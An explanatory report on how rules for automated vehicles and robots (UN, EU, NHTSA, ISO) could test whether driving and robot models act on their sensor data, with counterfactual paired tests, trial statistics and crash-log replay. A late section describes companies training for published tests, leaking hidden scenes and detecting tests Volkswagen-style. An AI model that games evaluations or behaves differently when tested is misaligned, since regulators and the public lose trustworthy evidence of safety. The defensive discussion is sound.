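Some of the compulsory track tests come in pairs, which makes it harder for a vehicle to pass while ignoring its sensor data. For vehicles that change lanes, the authority must test one situation where a lane change is possible and another where a vehicle approaching from behind prevents it. A car that always changes lanes, or never does, fails one of the two tests. However, the two situations can differ in other ways, so the car could be responding to one of those differences instead of the approaching vehicle.

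The overall standard requires the manufacturer to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with human drivers, both in total and in each scenario relevant to safety. After approval, the vehicle must record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, with the reason, time, place and software version. The required data don't include camera images. Without them, an investigator cannot rerun the model on the images it received before a crash and test whether changing them would have changed the action.

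### The test that removes the object again

In March 2026, the EU added detailed tests for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible for manufacturers to sell such cars in unlimited numbers. Under the earlier scheme, they could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

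In the main test, someone places an object on the car's intended path to represent the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The regulation lists eight locations, including behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop before reaching the object and continue once someone removes it. The task stays the same and one relevant fact changes, as in the trial with the moved cup. A car fails if it drives by habit and hits the object, or if it has learned to always stop at that spot and doesn't continue when the path is clear.

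The test shows that the car depends on its sensors as a group, but not that it depends on each of them. The system may even use sensors mounted in the car park. The regulation includes three other tests of sensing, and a car that neglects one working camera could get through most of them:

| Test | Car that ignores all its sensors | Car that neglects one camera but uses other sensors |
|---|---|---|
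| Object placed in the path, then removed | Fails | Passes if another sensor detects the object |
| Object that is hard to sense, placed at random | Fails | Fails if only that camera can detect the object |
| Sensor covered | Passes if a separate program notices and stops the car | Passes in the same way |
| Sensor's data link cut | Passes if a separate program notices and stops the car | Passes in the same way |

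The last two tests check whether the car detects a fault. They resemble the ablation experiments researchers use to study how much a model depends on its inputs, but a safe stop counts as a pass even if the driving model had been ignoring the image.

The manufacturer also strongly influences how hard the main test is, because it specifies the smallest relevant object and selects the scenarios that suit its car parks. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

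### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no authority has to approve a model before sale. These standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of them tests an automated driving system as a whole. NHTSA can examine a certification afterwards, and it can investigate safety defects and seek recalls.

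Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable standards, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened a query, AQ26002, the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind the certification. One issue is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without manual controls.

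NHTSA's summary of the query does not mention cameras, perception or the driving model. This is unsurprising, because a certification can be correct without establishing whether the car brakes for what its cameras show. NHTSA could attach conditions if a company applied for an exemption because its car cannot meet a standard, but a company that certifies full compliance doesn't need an exemption.

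Failure to act on sensor data could still count as a safety defect. It is hard to detect because investigators often start from crashes or complaints, as they did with Tesla's performance in fog and glare (EA26002). By then, a car may have failed to act on its camera data many times without consequence.

NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, and the proposed topics include safety cases and test methods. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new Global Technical Regulation does not automatically bind US manufacturers either. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives written reasons.

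### Where sensor neglect falls in the industry standards

Manufacturers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. EU law gives two of them indirect legal force by requiring assessors of driverless vehicles to be competent in ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448.

| Standard | What it covers | Does it cover neglect of a working camera? |
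|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Usually not, because nothing has broken |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, from limits in the intended function or foreseeable misuse | Yes, as a weakness in the function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Yes, as a flaw in the trained model |
| UL 4600 | What the safety case for an autonomous product should address | Yes, if the safety argument relies on the camera |

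The boundary between the first two standards is less clear than it appears in the table. EU law, using the same wording as ISO 26262, defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or "unintended behaviour" compared with the design intent. Designers don't intend a car to ignore its camera, so neglect could qualify. But EU law defines a fault as "an abnormal condition", and a network that learned in training to neglect its camera does so in every car while running exactly as built. Neglect fits better under operational safety, which EU law defines as covering hazards without system faults, with missed detections as an example.

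The classification matters because the methods differ. ISO 26262 relies heavily on self-diagnosis, redundancy and low failure rates. These wouldn't reveal that a network neglects a camera, since two computers running the same network would both neglect it and their outputs would match.

Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a working system behaves dangerously. For a camera, glare and fog are obvious candidates. For a model that neglects its sensor data, the triggering condition is any scene where the learned prior suggests the wrong action, such as a stationary car on a road where the car ahead was nearly always moving in training. This can happen in perfect weather. To find such scenes, engineers have to study what the training data made predictable as well as what makes an image hard to read.

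ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI. It covers requirements, training data, testing and the argument that an AI component is safe enough. UL 4600 covers the whole product and lists topics that its safety case must address, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. Both documents leave the choice of tests largely to the developer. An assessor would have good grounds to ask how the developer knows that the model uses its camera, but the developer could answer with either a counterfactual test or thousands of successful drives.

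### Robots under EU law

For factory robots, the standards ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 mostly concern the separate safety system. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, covers software more extensively. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, faults in a machine's control system and errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A robot arm that hits someone's hand while reaching for where a cup used to be could well breach that rule. The regulation does not specify a test that would reveal the problem beforehand.

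The EU Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which must stay within their defined task and range of movement and allow people to correct them at any time. It is debatable whether the term covers a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose training ends before sale, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

An outside body must assess a machine when self-evolving software performs a safety function. Suppose a VLA moves an arm and a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone approaches. The scanner performs the safety function, so this rule doesn't require an outside body to assess the VLA. That is reasonable for collisions, but not for harms a scanner can't measure.

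The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar gap. As passed, it treats AI in a machine as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the machine needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Their technical documentation must cover the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". An assessor might cite that phrase to ask how much a camera matters, but it appears in a list of design choices and does not require an experiment.

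The Act originally applied these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers can't rely on the original date. Most of the Act does not apply directly to approved road vehicles, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future driving rules.

Standards for humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that balance, is still a draft. These robots can fall over after a safety stop, which is a more basic problem than failing to act on sensor data. The two problems are connected, because a humanoid that fails to act on what a working camera reports may need to be stopped more often.

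### Which clauses require evidence of dependence?

The table separates evidence that an action depends on a sensor from evidence of a safe result or a correct response to a fault.

| Text and clause | What the manufacturer or tester must show | Evidence that actions depend on sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, safety case | No unreasonable risk | Possible; the published summaries mention no specific test |
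| EU 2022/1426, Annex II, 1.2 | The vehicle detects and responds to relevant objects | Implied, but no method given |
| EU 2022/1426, Annex III, Part 2, 3.3.1 | How each sensed variable affects behaviour | A description, not a test |
| EU 2022/1426, Annex III, Part 2, 4.1.2 | A safe response to simulated faults | No |
| EU 2022/1426, Annex III, Part 3, 7 | Perception robust to bad data and weather | No, and neglect may help a system pass |
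| EU 2026/481, Annex V, 8.2.3.2 | The car stops for an object and continues when it is gone | Yes, for the sensors as a group |
| EU 2026/481, Annex V, 8.2.6.1 and 8.2.7.2 | A safe response to a covered or disconnected sensor | No |
| US federal safety standards | Mostly equipment and crash protection | Silent on driving models |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Faults and errors of logic cause no hazard | Silent |
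| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Silent |

The second row leaves the most room for interpretation. A car that always slows at a particular crossing behaves safely when a pedestrian is there, but it isn't responding to the pedestrian. An authority that took "respond" literally would also need to see what the car does at the same crossing when nobody is there. The 2022 rules already let the authority request that test.

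## What could certification and oversight add?

Certification could add direct evidence that a machine acts on what its sensors report. The manufacturer would claim this in its safety case and test it on scenes the policy had not trained on. After approval, oversight could add records detailed enough for an investigator to rerun a decision with one input changed. The test methods already exist, so the difficulties are mostly practical. For example, testing requires many trials, and software updates quickly make the results out of date.

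The rules are still open to change. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which governs motor sport and represents motoring clubs, described the UN regulations of June 2026 as the start of an evolving framework. The UN group due to revise them will hold its first meeting on 7 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A sample claim for a delivery robot

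The following example is an illustration and does not come from any regulator or standard. Suppose a company wants approval for a delivery robot that travels on pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second, in daylight or under street lights. Its safety case makes this claim:

*In its approved conditions, the robot stops for obstacles because it senses them.*

The word "because" demands more than a record of safe stops, since a robot can also stop out of habit. The company can break the claim into four smaller ones:

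| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot notices when a sensor fails | Engineers cover, freeze, delay and tilt each sensor in turn, and time the alarm | It drives on with a frozen picture |
| Its movement changes when the scene changes | Paired runs with and without an obstacle, and runs with the obstacle moved | It stops at the same spot whether or not anything is there |
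| It recognises when it cannot sense well enough | Runs in increasingly thick fog and stronger glare, with a separate measurement of visibility | It keeps its speed when it can no longer detect obstacles within its stopping distance |
| It reaches a safe state after an alarm | Engineers trigger alarms on pavements, ramps and road crossings | It stops in the middle of a crossing |

Each sub-claim needs numbers. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from full speed. It must therefore slow down whenever it can't reliably detect an obstacle at that distance plus a margin.

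If the robot has a separate safety scanner, engineers should run the second set of tests twice, once with the scanner on to see whether the complete system stops the robot, and once with it off, on a closed track, to see whether the policy alone does. To find out whether the policy fails to act on a particular sensor's data, they also need obstacles that only that sensor can detect.

The main claim could be false even if all four sub-claims pass their tests. If the engineers tested the robot only with boxes and dummies, it might drive into a dog's lead stretched across the pavement. The engineers therefore also have to justify their choice of obstacles in the safety case.

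Published proposals are more general. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Canadian paper from November 2025 on verifying that safety claims are traceable. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sets out 149 criteria for industrial robots and applies them to 324 models. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in only a few areas. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers checked against experts' opinions. They made the process conservative, so it may have marked some models down for things their developers had not reported.

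### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the delivery robot meets an obstacle in each of 3,000 independent trials and stops every time. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If the robot completes 3,000 trials without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 0.1% of encounters, or once in 1,000. If it fails once in those trials, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Testers who want to allow one failure and still support the 0.1% limit need about 4,740 trials.

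A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A robot that meets 50 obstacles a day would hit one every 20 days. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trials, which is realistic only in simulation. The testers would then have to show that the simulation matches reality. So 3,000 trials can rule out severe neglect of the sensors, but they can't show on their own that the robot is safe enough. A good robot could also fail the test, since one that fails only once in 10,000 encounters has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

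Testers can do fewer runs without an obstacle than with one, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision. If the robot never stops needlessly in 59 independent runs, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it stops needlessly in less than 5% of such runs.

These figures assume independent trials, and repeating a scene adds less information than trying a new one. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenes with 30 runs each. If the robot always succeeds or always fails in a given scene, the repeats add nothing. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. In practice the repeats add something, and statisticians use an approximate correction:

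effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of trials, m is the number of trials per scene, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that the robot never fails:

| How the testers divide 3,000 trials | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 scenes, once each | 3,000 | 0.1% |
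| 300 scenes, 10 times each | 545 | 0.5% |
| 100 scenes, 30 times each | 194 | 1.5% |
| 10 scenes, 300 times each | 20 | 14% |

Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They could estimate it from a measurement that varies, such as the robot's distance from the obstacle when it stops, or from the failures of an earlier version.

Different scenes can also share conditions that affect the results. Trials on three thousand pavements in one city in June provide little evidence about how a robot will behave in snow. The bound applies only to the mix of scenes the testers sampled from, so a company that moves its robots to a city with different weather or street furniture needs new trials there.

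### When an update makes the evidence out of date

The trial results apply to one version of the policy. Retraining can change any of its responses, so the count should start again when the network's weights change. It should also start again after a change to the camera, its mounting or the image processing, because the policy then receives different images. A new customer app needs no retest if engineers can show that it cannot affect the driving.

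A company that retrains its policy every week would need 156,000 trials a year if it ran 3,000 after each update. It could save effort by running 3,000 fresh scenes only after large updates and 300 after small ones. The shorter test would almost certainly reveal a jump in the failure rate to 5%, but a robot whose rate had risen from 0.1% to 0.3% would still have a 41% chance of passing. The company could improve its chance of catching such a small rise by replaying recorded sensor data through the old and new versions, then running real trials of the scenes where their actions differ most.

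Proposals before the UN groups differ on how to treat model updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would regulate how a company handles data, validation and changes to its models, so they would not have to test the AI in specific products or re-approve model updates. The UN paper mentioned earlier treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation. The two approaches are compatible if the company's approved procedure includes new counterfactual tests after each update.

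Comparisons between versions also need stable definitions. According to NHTSA, Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. The regulator asked Tesla how it defines the term and whether the definition has changed. It also asked about relevant changes planned for the next 120 days.

### The questions to Tesla as a model for disclosure

NHTSA wrote to Tesla in July 2026 to investigate crashes in poor visibility, but regulators could ask many of the same questions of any company whose machines rely on cameras. In its reply, Tesla has to state the conditions in which its system recognises poor visibility and keeps driving, those in which it recognises poor visibility and hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. The last answer is especially useful because, to give it, a company has to look for conditions its system fails to recognise.

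NHTSA also asked for separate time intervals, starting when the fog or glare first comes into view. The table shows why the starting point matters, using invented times for the first two steps in a car travelling at 30 metres per second:

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view, and the system recognises it | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| The system alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
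| The driver reacts | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |

The car travels 184 metres in all. If the company reported only the half-second between recognition and alert, its system would look fast.

For the other half of the calculation, NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects. It also asked how accurately the system measures relative speed. It wants each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the density of the fog where known. If the system in the example could detect a stopped car in that fog from only 80 metres away, the vehicle would be travelling far too fast. Where Tesla has no measurements or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions, and on what basis.

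NHTSA also asked about the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla must give the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or dust, the number of correct and false detections, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the software. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The mileage will help to calculate crash rates, but NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break it down by weather, so it won't give a crash rate for fog.

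A general disclosure form would need one more question, because most of the letter concerns poor visibility and a policy can ignore a clear image. For each sensor, the company could list the facts that should change the machine's action and, for each fact, report trials in which only that fact changed.

The letter also shows how a regulator can enforce disclosure while protecting trade secrets. An incomplete or late answer can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla can request confidential treatment for part of its answers if it also supplies a redacted public version. A regulator that required similar disclosure before approval could publish the conditions, times and ranges, which drivers need, and keep the training examples confidential.

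### Logs that let investigators rerun a decision

An investigator can find out whether a crashed car's plan depended on its camera by running the same model on the recorded images, then on altered versions, and comparing the plans. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that when a car has no human driver, the driving system's records may be the only account of the crash.

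The UN group responsible for recorder requirements decided that the recorder should mainly help monitor overall safety and show when the driving system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022). The guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped records of events, such as switching the system on or off, and for data on the vehicle's movement and its sensors around a collision. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed amendments on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026).

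A record of detected objects would show whether a perception module had reported a pedestrian. But an end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, and an investigator can't use one to rerun a model that takes images as input. In March 2025, the European Commission submitted a proposal on data recording for end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

For a replay, the log has to contain the exact images the model received, the car's state, the route instruction, anything the model retained from earlier images, the software version and the random numbers it used. The investigator first reruns the decision unchanged. If the model doesn't closely reproduce the recorded action, the log is incomplete or the software differs, and further tests prove little. If it does, the investigator erases the pedestrian from the images and runs the model again with the same random numbers. An unchanged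 plan would show that seeing the pedestrian had no effect on that decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan lists reproducibility among the problems of end-to-end driving, so even requiring that the unchanged rerun reproduce the recorded action would be an advance.

A car can feasibly store uncompressed camera data for short periods. Eight cameras recording two-megapixel images at 12 bits per pixel and 30 images a second produce 720 megabytes a second. Thirty seconds take up about 22 gigabytes, but an hour takes up 2.6 terabytes. A car could therefore save the half-minute around each crash and a few random seconds of ordinary driving. The random samples could reveal that the driving model neglects sensor data before this causes a crash. They would also contain images of passers-by, so access to them would need to be restricted.

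For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for the available logs, videos with and without annotations, and a picture of the path the system had planned. It did not ask for a working copy of the model. Investigators can compare what the cameras recorded with what the car planned, but to test whether the camera input led to the plan, they would need Tesla to rerun the model or let them rerun it.

### Hidden scenes, and how companies might game them

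Publishing a test encourages companies to train for it. For example, some robot arms pass LIBERO's standard test largely by repeating movements learned in training. Assessors could publish the kinds of scene they use but keep the particular scenes secret. Each scene would have to fall within the approved conditions, and assessors would have to check that another controller or a person can handle it.

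Assessors should use each hidden physical scene for only one round of testing, because a connected car can send its camera images to the manufacturer during the test. They also have to limit the number of attempts. A robot that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing. If its company can try ten times, the robot has a 40% chance of passing at least once, even with new scenes each time.

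If a simulation test runs on the manufacturer's computer, the manufacturer can copy the test scenes. Running it on the assessor's computer instead would give the assessor the model, which is a valuable trade secret. A sealed computer run by a third party would protect both the scenes and the model. For counterfactual tests, the assessor only needs to supply inputs and read the resulting actions. Swapping activations requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator could reserve for investigations.

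A company could also design its product to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and to reduce emissions fully only then. Testing ordinary customers' vehicles on public roads makes such cheating harder. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, specifies cameras, satellite positioning and lidar for on-road evaluations (*On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance*, 2026). Such equipment can give assessors a record of what was in front of a car, independent of the manufacturer's logs.

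According to GlobalAutoRegs, China, the UK and the engineering society SAE each proposed wording on confirmatory testing, in which an authority checks a manufacturer's claims. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed guidance on assessing the datasets used for AI. Confirmatory testing should be paired with dataset assessment, because an assessor can't tell whether a scene is new to a model without knowing what was in its training data.

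### Should regulators judge outcomes or internals?

Many regulators prefer to set a required level of safety and leave the technology to the manufacturer. The UN group's mandate calls for proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Dutch proposal would go further by regulating a company's procedures instead of setting technical requirements for AI. The European Commission, however, argued in its 2022 regulation that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement performance tests because automated driving is so complex. Japan wants the UN group to consider whether end-to-end models need requirements of their own.

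The moved-cup test fits the first view because it measures an outcome. The tester changes the scene and watches the action, which works equally well on a classical controller. The test differs from an ordinary performance test by adding a second run in which repeating the usual action would be wrong.

Evidence from inside the network is a weaker basis for a pass mark. Wulff and Cangelosi's fast method for estimating the effect of an activation swap worked well for one robot model and hardly at all for another. A regulator that required a particular result from such a method might reject safe designs or approve unsafe ones. Internal evidence is more useful for finding out why a machine failed a test.

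Supporters of judging outcomes can also point to measurements that give warning before a crash. The European Commission tested several on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Regulators could use such measurements to detect some dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. But a car that doesn't use its camera data on an open road may keep a normal distance from other vehicles until it meets a stationary one.

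### Costs, and the comparison with human drivers

During a separate investigation of traffic violations, Tesla called three large information requests in short succession "unduly burdensome", according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla buys time on FSD probe*. It had 8,313 records left to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA (2026) granted it more time. For the visibility investigation, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight questions, including those on crash data and software changes. The questions on recognisable conditions, alert times and sensing range kept their original August deadline, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These questions may therefore be among the easier ones to answer, though the memo does not show how fully Tesla answered them.

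Tests would cost small companies more per robot. If each of 3,000 real trials takes two people ten minutes, and each person's time costs $50 an hour, the trials cost $50,000. That is $2.50 per robot for a company with 20,000 robots and $1,000 per robot for one with 50. Shared test tracks and simulators would narrow the gap, and a regulator could require less of a light robot that moves at walking pace than of a car.

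A small manufacturer could also buy a driving system that has already passed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper considers approving driving systems separately from vehicles, which would avoid repeating assessments for each vehicle type. The paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Sensor grounding is another problem, because a new camera viewpoint can disrupt a policy, as it did with π0. If moving a camera to a different bumper similarly disrupts a driving model, part of the test has to take place in the finished vehicle.

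Driving examiners can assume that a learner who sees a child in the road will try to brake, so they don't need to put a dummy in the road and then repeat the journey without it. The tests on AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models show that nobody can assume this of a driving model. A flaw in a model is also present in every vehicle that runs it, so it can endanger more people than one careless driver can.

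People make similar mistakes, such as looking towards a motorcycle and then pulling out in front of it, so a driving model should not have to be perfect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN guidance uses a competent and careful human driver as its "technology-neutral comparator" and lets manufacturers choose among several ways of applying it. This standard sets how safely the machine must drive, but not what evidence is needed to prove that it does. Testers could make the comparison fairer by testing people on the same paired scenes in a driving simulator, which would also reveal any scenes too hard for a careful driver.
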